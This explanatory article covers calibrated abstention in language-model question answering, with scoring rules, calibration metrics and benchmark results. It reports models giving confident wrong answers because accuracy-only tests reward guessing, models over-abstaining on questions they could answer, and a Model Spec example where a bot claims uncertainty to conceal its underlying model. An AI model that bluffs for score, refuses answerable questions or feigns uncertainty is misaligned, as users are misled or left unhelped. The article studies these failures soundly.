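# Calibrated Abstention in Language Model Question Answering

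## What it means for a system to abstain

Calibrated abstention means that a question-answering system declines a question when its chance of being right is too low, and answers otherwise. The systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of text, and which drive chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a student asks one of them who wrote the novel *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*. It may correctly answer "Anne Brontë", wrongly answer "Charlotte Brontë", her better-known sister, or abstain by saying "I don't know".

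If the system says "I don't know", the student knows she still has to look the author up. If it gives the wrong answer, "Charlotte Brontë", she has no reason to look, and the error goes into her essay. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an explanation for general readers, accordingly ranks errors below abstentions. How much worse an error is depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator. A guess can even be better than an abstention for someone who only wants a lead to check for herself, or who is taking an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers.

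### Four senses of one word

Researchers use "abstention" to mean several different things. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026), a position paper on how tests should treat declining to answer, distinguishes four meanings.

| Construct | When it applies | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic abstention | Confidence falls below a threshold | "I don't know who wrote it." |
| Prescriptive or safety refusal | A policy rules out the natural answer | "I can't help with that." |
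| Partial or contextual answer | A full answer is unwarranted, but some information is available | "One of the Brontë sisters, but I'm not sure which." |
| Recursion-theoretic "I don't know" | Consistent reasoning would force a made-up answer | None: it is a function in a theorem |

The recursion-theoretic entry is unlike the others. It comes from a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about idealized systems that, if they answer one wording of a problem correctly, also answer every equivalent wording correctly. If such a system always answers, it must give wrong answers infinitely often on certain classes of problems, some of them in basic arithmetic. A system can avoid this only by computing, at least implicitly, a function that marks where to give up. Ravikumar does not equate this function with any practical confidence cutoff, and it can be ignored for questions such as who wrote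 a novel.

The kind of abstention that matters in question answering is epistemic abstention, in which a system declines to answer because it is unsure or because the question has no answer. "In what year did Charlotte Brontë publish *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*?" has no correct answer, however much the system knows, because its premise is false. A question can also be unanswerable because the system lacks the means to find out, as in Ravikumar's example of asking for the current time in a particular village when the model has no tool to look it up. "Who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*?" does have an answer, so whether a system should abstain depends on what it can recall. Such questions are harder to build a test around because the ones a model should decline differ from model to model.

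In a policy refusal, the system declines because a rule forbids the answer, which it may well have. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives a clear example. A confidential instruction tells the model never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions contain that word. The approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that", although the word is in the model's instructions. In another example, a company wants to hide that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When asked about it, Fred is supposed to reply that it is not sure. This reply reads exactly like an abstention but is due to a rule rather than uncertainty, so wording is an unreliable way to tell the two apart.

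Some of the literature counts policy refusals as abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query. It models the decision with three scores between 0 and 1: *a*(*x*), how answerable the query *x* is; *c*(*x*, *y*), the model's confidence in a candidate answer *y*; and *h*, how well the query and the answer agree with human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. In between, a rule chosen by the designer combines the scores. Policy refusals enter through *h*, so removing it brings the definition close to the narrower one that excludes them. The broad definition suits a survey that also covers safety. It is a poor fit for measuring whether a system can tell its good answers from its bad ones, because a model that reliably declines dangerous requests may still routinely invent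 authors. Ravikumar excludes refusals from his proposed scoring for much the same reason.

Hedged answers fall between answering and abstaining. Wen and colleagues call them partial abstention and give the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Unlike a full abstention, such a reply still proposes an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. It also expresses uncertainty, which an unhedged answer does not. These replies don't fit well into the usual division of correct, incorrect and abstained, as Kalai and colleagues concede about their own scheme.

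Requests for clarification are harder to classify. If the student asks only "Who wrote *The Tenant*?", she may mean Anne Brontë's novel or the one by Roland Topor, and a sensible model asks which. The student can resolve this uncertainty in a few words because it concerns her question, but nothing she adds will help a model that doesn't know the author's name. In the Model Spec, OpenAI treats clarification as a tradeoff between the risk of acting on incomplete information and the burden of asking. Kalai and colleagues count a request for more context as a form of abstention, whereas Wen and colleagues describe it as a step that can follow one. It seems clearer to separate clarification from abstention, though the distinction probably disappears in a test that allows only one reply per question, because nobody is there to respond.

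### Where an answer comes from

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the question and whatever text it has produced so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply *w*₁…*w*ₙ is the product of the steps:

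p(*w*₁…*w*ₙ) = p(*w*₁) × p(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × p(*w*ₙ | *w*₁…*w*ₙ₋₁)

After "The author is", a language model assigns some probability to each of the tokens that begin "Anne", "Charlotte" and "Emily". "I don't know" is another sequence of tokens, and how likely the model is to output it instead of a name depends on their relative probabilities.

These probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. As OpenAI explains, this text has no labels marking statements as true or false; the model receives only examples of fluent language. Later stages adjust the model towards useful replies, and developers can use them to make "I don't know" more likely when that is the right response. Even then, the probability of a sentence differs from the probability that it is true. For example, "Anne Brontë", "It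 was Anne Brontë" and "Anne, the youngest of the sisters" all state the same fact, so the probability of that answer is divided among them.

A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine the probabilities. Parametric memory is what a model can recall from these weights alone, without search or supplied documents. When asked for a title it lacks, a model still computes a probability for every possible next token, and some continuation has the highest probability, whereas a catalogue would return an empty result. Kalai and colleagues note that a neural network is a less reliable store of publication titles than a database filled from the same training text.

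Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with the first author's doctoral dissertation. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots for its title, and none searched the web. GPT-4o gave a title and the year 2002, DeepSeek gave a different title from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third from MIT in 2007. All three titles were plausible for a machine-learning researcher, but none was correct, and the dissertation dates from 2001.

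Parametric memory is predictably weak in at least two areas: events after the training text was collected, and people and works that the text rarely mentions. Wen and colleagues list test collections built around each.

Before answering, a system with search sends a query to a search engine or document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. If a passage contains a title, the model becomes very likely to produce that title, even if it would have favoured another without the passage. Errors are still possible because the search can return a page about a different Kalai, the page can be wrong, or the model can misread it. With search, the system abstains because it failed to find the answer rather than because it failed to recall it. Search can't help with some questions, such as those Kalai and colleagues mention about birthdays that nobody has made public.

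### Calibration and discrimination

To abstain at the right moments, a system needs some measure of how likely its answer is to be right. This measure is its confidence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. It may come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or a figure the model writes when asked.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. Of 100 answers that a calibrated system gives at 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident at that level; if 95 are, it is underconfident. Written as a condition, for every level *p*,

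P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician Philip Dawid's comparison with a weather forecaster. Dawid's standard applies to each forecast value separately, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A weaker standard would require only that the average forecast match the share of rainy days over the year.

Even the strict standard doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella because they are the same on wet and dry days. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly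 chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

A system can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A "flat" system attaches 70% confidence to every answer, so its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. A "boastful" system attaches 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 97.8%, nearly 28 points too high. With a cutoff at 97%, the boastful system would withhold exactly its 30 wrong answers. The flat system cannot do this, because any cutoff keeps or drops all its answers together. However, a user who wants only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right would receive all 100 from the boastful system, including the 30 errors.

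The overconfident system is also much easier to fix than the flat one. Anyone with a record of its past answers can relabel 99% as "almost certainly right" and 95% as "almost certainly wrong". Relabelling can't help the flat system, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

Ravikumar argues for reporting calibration alongside accuracy by comparing two models. One is right 70% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer, while the other is right 50% of the time and states 50% confidence in every answer. He considers only the second model safe where errors have serious consequences. Its confidence does match its accuracy, but because that confidence is the same for every answer, users can't use it to tell which half of the answers are right. A cautious user can therefore only ignore the model entirely.

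Neither property is the same as knowing a lot. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge how far to trust what it knows.

### Declining the right questions

A high rate of abstention is not in itself a good sign. Two quantities describe the trade-off: coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 40. If it declines exactly the 40 it would have got wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is zero. If it declines 40 at random, its coverage is still 60%, but on average it declines 24 questions it would have got right and answers 24 wrongly. Its selective risk is then 40%, the same as if it had never abstained.

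Wen and colleagues collect measures that capture this difference. Abstention precision is the share of a system's abstentions that were appropriate. Abstention recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the system abstained. In this example, both are 40% when the system declines questions at random and 100% when it declines exactly the questions it should. Declining questions unnecessarily is called over-abstention.

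These measures depend heavily on which abstentions the labelers consider appropriate. If they accept abstention only on unanswerable questions, a model that declines to say who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall* because it cannot recall the author counts as over-abstaining, even though declining was its best option.

### Wrong names and lost sources

The answer "Charlotte Brontë", given without any sign of doubt, is a confident wrong attribution, an error that assigns a work, statement or fact to the wrong person or source. The surname may have helped produce the error. "Brontë" is an associative cue, a word or name strongly linked to a particular answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Here it is linked to Charlotte, the author of *Jane Eyre*.

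People make errors that look similar. Source memory is memory of where a piece of knowledge came from, as distinct from the knowledge itself. A reader may remember that the heroine of Anne Brontë's *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall* leaves a drunken husband, but not whether they learned this from the book, a lecture or a television series. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for judging where such a memory came from.

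## Scoring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. But a guess has some chance of earning the point. In their 2025 explanation for general readers, Kalai and colleagues consider a model that has no information about a person's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 27 points and give more than 9,900 wrong answers. A model that always abstains would score zero and rank lower.

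Guessing raises scores even more on multiple-choice tests. Ravikumar notes that a random pick among the four options on MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, earns a quarter of a point on average.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove the general case. Suppose a grader scores every reply 0 or 1, gives abstentions 0, and gives 1 to at least one of a finite set of possible answers. The probabilities a model assigns to each answer being accepted must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. That probability is the answer's expected score, and an abstention scores zero, so abstaining is never the best reply, however uncertain the model is.

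Developers use test scores to choose training data, algorithms and the model to release, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this favours models that guess. Ravikumar points to a more direct influence, since developers also train models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and reward only replies that produce the matching number. Neither paper measures how much of today's guessing comes from such scoring. Scoring can't be the only influence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through later training while the main benchmarks stayed the same, as Ravikumar acknowledges.

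### How common tests treat "I don't know"

Nine of the ten evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined in mid-2025 give essentially no credit for abstaining. The ten come from four prominent leaderboards. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while the other two each rank models on a single test. SWE-bench has 2,294 software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields.

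The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, but even there abstaining earns little credit. "I don't know" would probably earn 3 or 4, the grade for a reply that doesn't help the user, while a reply judged fair despite factual errors or hallucinations can earn 5 or 6. The wider HELM collection includes questions whose listed answer is that nobody can tell, notably in a test of social bias, but these are on its safety leaderboard.

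Since 2025, at least one widely read ranking has begun to take some account of abstention. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one.

### When answering pays

To stop rewarding blind guesses, a test can deduct points for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the error penalty. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

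*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*L*) = *p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

Answering pays when this exceeds the zero that an abstention earns:

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The correctness threshold is *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Penalties of *L* = 0, 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Suppose a model is 60% sure that Anne Brontë wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*. At *L* = 1 it should answer, because the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At *L* = 3 it should abstain, because the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

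This rule is much older than language models. Kalai et al. and Ravikumar both credit it to C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstentions. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), and the last of these equals −*L*. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3 for an error. Ravikumar gives the formula for any set of three rewards:

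*t* = (*R*_abstain − *R*_wrong) / (*R*_right − *R*_wrong).

If a right answer earns more than an abstention and a wrong answer earns no more than an abstention, the ranking of systems depends only on *t*. Reporting scores across the whole range of *t* therefore covers every such choice of rewards.

The rule only helps a system whose estimate of *p* is accurate. If a model estimates an 80% chance of being correct but is right only 60% of the time, it will answer at *L* = 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

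### Two systems, 100 questions

Two hypothetical systems receive the same 100 questions. System A gets 50 right and 48 wrong, and abstains on 2. System B gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40. The net score is the number of right answers minus *L* times the number of wrong answers.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Coverage | 98% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 49% | 25% |
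| Wrong answers as a share of all non-correct replies | 96% | 27% |
| Net score at *L* = 0 | 50 | 45 |
| Net score at *L* = 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Net score at *L* = 3 | −94 | 0 |
| Net score at *L* = 9 | −382 | −90 |

System A has higher accuracy, but System B scores higher when *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1. A abstains 38 fewer times than B and has 5 more right answers and 33 more wrong ones. A therefore scores higher only if *L* is less than 5/33 of a point, or about 0.15.

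A system scores higher than one that never answers only when its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds *t*. At *L* = 3, *t* is three quarters, which is also the share of B's answers that are right, so B scores the same as a system that never answers. *t* rises above A's accuracy when *L* is just over 1, and at *L* = 9 both A and B score lower than a system that never answers.

Some of these measures are easy to improve without making a system more useful. A system can reduce its selective risk to zero by answering only the question it is most confident about. The share of non-correct replies that are wrong improves even when a system abstains on questions it would have answered correctly. If B also abstained on 20 of the 45 questions it answered correctly, this share would fall from 27% to 20%.

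Ravikumar shows similar reversals in published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy, with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest, with 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong, because it left three quarters of the questions unanswered. At *L* = 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and falls to sixth place, just below Claude 3 Haiku at −14.5. At *L* = 2, the two models that abstained most often take the top two places.

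A system that never answered would have beaten all eight models at both penalties. The best of them, o1-preview, was right on only 47.0% of the questions it attempted, below the 50% needed to match such a system at *L* = 1. Ravikumar accepts that a leaderboard topped by a system that never answers doesn't measure capability. He proposes publishing scores over a range of thresholds, so that readers can see how heavily errors must be penalized before each model stops being worth consulting, which for o1-preview happens at a threshold of 47%.

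### Measures of confidence

Counts of right, wrong and abstained replies describe a system at the one cutoff it happened to use. If the system also gives a confidence for each answer, an evaluator can work out what other cutoffs would have done. Take five answers, listed from most to least confident:

| Confidence | Result | Coverage down to this answer | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 20% | 0% |
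| 0.8 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.6 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.5 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it is the average risk across all levels of coverage, here about 0.20, and lower is better. The area depends on both how many answers are right and how well confidence ranks them. It does not measure the system's own decisions about when to abstain, so it does not penalize a model that ranks its answers perfectly but never declines a question.

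The counts for systems A and B give only one point on each system's curve. B may be better at selecting which questions to abstain on, or A may have abstained too rarely. If A withheld its 38 least confident answers to match B's coverage, its selective risk could be anywhere from 17% to 80%, depending on how many of those answers were wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from the frequency of being right. An evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

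ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. With all five answers in one bin, average confidence is 0.7 and the share of correct answers is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.10. It rises to 0.22 with the top two answers in one bin and the other three in another, and to 0.38 with a separate bin for each answer. A sample this small exaggerates the effect, but Ravikumar warns that the choice of bins can also change results materially on real tests, and asks leaderboards to state their binning method.

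A low ECE doesn't mean a system avoids false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100%. They raise this because Humanity's Last Exam reports accuracy alongside calibration error, which it treats as a loose sign of hallucination.

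The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

The five answers score 0.19. If an answer has a true probability *q* of being right and the system states confidence *c*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

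Only the squared term (*c* − *q*)² depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* = *q*. A system therefore gets its best expected score by stating its true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. But the score combines calibration and discrimination in a single number, so a poor score can't be traced to one or the other.

AUROC measures only discrimination. In the five-answer example, there are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not measure accuracy, so a system with one right answer in 100 scores a perfect 1 if that answer has the highest confidence.

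The earlier flat system (70% confidence on every answer) and boastful system (99% on right answers, 95% on wrong ones) show how much these measures can conflict.

| Measure | Better when | Flat system | Boastful system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per confidence level | lower | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 1 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | lower | 0.30 | 0.05 |

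The flat system has a perfect ECE, even though its constant confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. It also has a better Brier score, because that metric heavily penalises the overconfident system for assigning 95% confidence to wrong answers. The overconfident system does much better on AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve.

Calibration is also harder to compare between models when evaluators measure it only on the questions each model answered. In the SimpleQA results that Ravikumar re-scored, abstention rates ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%. A model that answers only when its confidence is high may look better calibrated for that reason alone, so he wants evaluators to report coverage next to any calibration figure.

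### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are test questions that state the scores for errors and abstentions. One question might specify that the model loses one point for an error, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Another might specify that only correct answers count, so the model should make its best guess. A closed rubric leaves the scoring unstated, so the model has to guess how sure it should be before answering.

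They tested this idea with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a mitigation, their term for a method that reduces false answers. The mitigation they used was a simple consistency check, in which a model answers twice independently and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

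In the table below, each cell gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, *L* = 0 | Closed rubric, *L* = 1 | Open rubric, *L* = 0 | Open rubric, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
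| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The closed-rubric columns show scores for the same replies at two penalties, so the difference between them is the error rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut errors from about 28% of questions to 9%. GPT-5 went from about 44% to 14%, Grok 4 from 47% to 15% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 30% to 20%. But accuracy also fell for all four models, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models.

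With open rubrics, the check improved every score. At *L* = 1, this had little to do with the rubric being open, since the check also helped when the penalty was unstated. The open rubric made a difference at *L* = 0, where the question includes an instruction never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of two answers. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 there came from that choice, not from abstention. This result shows that a system that knows the scoring can use its second answer in whichever way suits the test, so it no longer has to give up accuracy for caution.

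Stating the penalty also helped without the check. At *L* = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, however, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Fewer than 75% of their answers were right at *L* = 3 and fewer than 90% at *L* = 9, although they were instructed to answer only when at least that certain. Under a closed rubric, a negative score might only mean that the model didn't know about the penalty. Here the question stated the penalty, so the negative scores are much stronger evidence of overconfidence.

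The study isn't a fair contest between the four models, because the researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs.

In a second comparison, between two smaller OpenAI models, changing the instructions reversed the accuracy ranking. When the models were not told how answers would be scored, o4-mini got 20.6% of SimpleQA right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got only 16.0% right, but it also got just 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. When both were asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

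GPT-5-mini's errors also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the new guesses were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Even so, its selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, was about 57% under the closed rubric, compared with 79% for o4-mini. These rates depend on the set-up. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported 22% right and 26% wrong for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 24% right and 75% wrong for o4-mini.

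### Objections to open rubrics

People rarely state a penalty for errors when they ask a chatbot a question. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use in this respect. They reply that people also adjust to the setting, since students know whether they are taking an exam and how it will be marked, and guess more there than in everyday life. This is a good reason to test whether a model can adjust, but it doesn't establish that the model's default level of caution is sensible, which matters more to someone who never states a threshold. Testing the default would still require closed questions, with a penalty suited to each context.

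Hedged answers are also hard to score. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues contrast two replies to a question about a date: "September 30", which is a bluff, and "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer reply may be honest and useful, but a test that demands an exact date gives it no credit. In the 2026 paper, they call their division of answers into right, wrong and abstained deliberately simple and say that tests should eventually handle phrases such as "I would guess". Long answers are even harder to score, because a text such as a biography can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Ravikumar regards scoring abstention in such text as an open problem.

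The harm an error does also depends on how the answer is used. Kalai and colleagues respond that with a stated penalty, the grader doesn't have to judge how serious each error is, and that testing at several penalties covers different needs. This approach handles differences between uses better than differences between errors. A single *L* penalizes a sign that overstates an elevator's capacity as much as one that understates it, although the first can endanger people and the second mostly wastes space.

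Higher penalties also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key on scores. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU by Gema and colleagues (2025), which found errors in 6.49% of the questions. If every error caused the grader to reject a right answer, a model that answered every question correctly would have a measured accuracy of 93.5%. At *L* = 9, its average score would be only 0.35.

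## The main tests and what current models score

Two families of test measure abstention. One asks factual questions that have an answer, and the other includes questions that have none.

### Factual questions with an answer

SimpleQA (Wei et al., OpenAI, 2024) contains questions that people wrote to have one short answer each. A question was included only if a second person independently gave the same answer. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA Verified (Google, 2025) cuts the set to 1,000 questions, removes wrong answer keys and near-duplicates, and balances the topics.

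Both tests report an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. If a model attempts *a* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, this works out as

F = 2*c* / (*N* + *a*).

One more guess raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than *c*/(*N* + *a*), which is half the current F-score. With an F-score of 0.6, a model gains from any guess that is more than 30% likely to be right, so the F-score discourages blind guesses but still rewards many that are probably wrong.

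AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter test. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The models answer without search or other tools. They are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they are not told the penalty for a wrong answer.

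A second language model sorts the replies into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstained,

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The error penalty is 1, so the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being correct. Partial answers earn zero, like abstentions, so a model can avoid the penalty by rounding a figure it is unsure of.

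### Scores in autumn 2026

In October 2026 the company Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 3,000-question version of its test without the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The net score doesn't show how often a model abstains. The table below compares the leader and the most accurate model with four older models, which were tested on the 6,000-question version. Two figures in each row are published. The rest are calculated from those two using the definitions, so they may be off by about a point. Selective risk here excludes partial answers.

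| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% | 46% |
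| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% | 58% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Carbon scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would still score about 17, whereas all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA scored below zero without the consistency check, though the questions were different.

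With 3,000 questions, the standard error of a net score is roughly 1 to 1.5 points. So Carbon's lead is probably real, but the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in early September, with 44 to Fable 5.1's 43, but it is not among the top three on the new version. Most models score lower on the new version because it leaves out the easy questions, although Fable rose to 46.

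Scores rose quickly over the year. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested at launch scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 33 in Artificial Analysis' ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at that time but came third because it answered 37% of the questions incorrectly.

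### What a hallucination rate counts

On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the answer. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, among the lowest at launch, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable 5.1's rate is much higher, at 69%, but only 22% of its replies are wrong.

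In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest error rate on the older version, at 1%. It is a very small model that presumably knew few of the answers and abstained on most questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest error rate on the new version, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, which implies an accuracy below 50%, so its error rate is low partly because it abstains on many questions.

Unnecessary abstentions also lower the hallucination rate. This matters for Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, which doesn't use the net score but gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.1 replaced abstentions on 1% of the questions with right answers. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, and its net score would rise by one point, as it should. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% to 71%, so the two measures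 would contribute slightly less to its index score, 8.35 points instead of 8.36.

### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not. It sorts the unanswerable ones into six overlapping types. The leopard question comes from the paper, and the other examples are invented.

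| Type | Why a direct answer is wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established an answer | "What did Anne Brontë dream on her last night?" |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | "Who holds the marathon world record?" |
| Subjective | The answer depends on taste or values | "Is *Jane Eyre* better than *Emma*?" |
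| Underspecified context | The situation lacks necessary details | "How many apples does Tom have left?" |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | "Who wrote *The Tenant*?" |

Most of the questions come from existing collections. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary test problems and deleted everything before the final question, leaving only a question like the one about Tom's apples.

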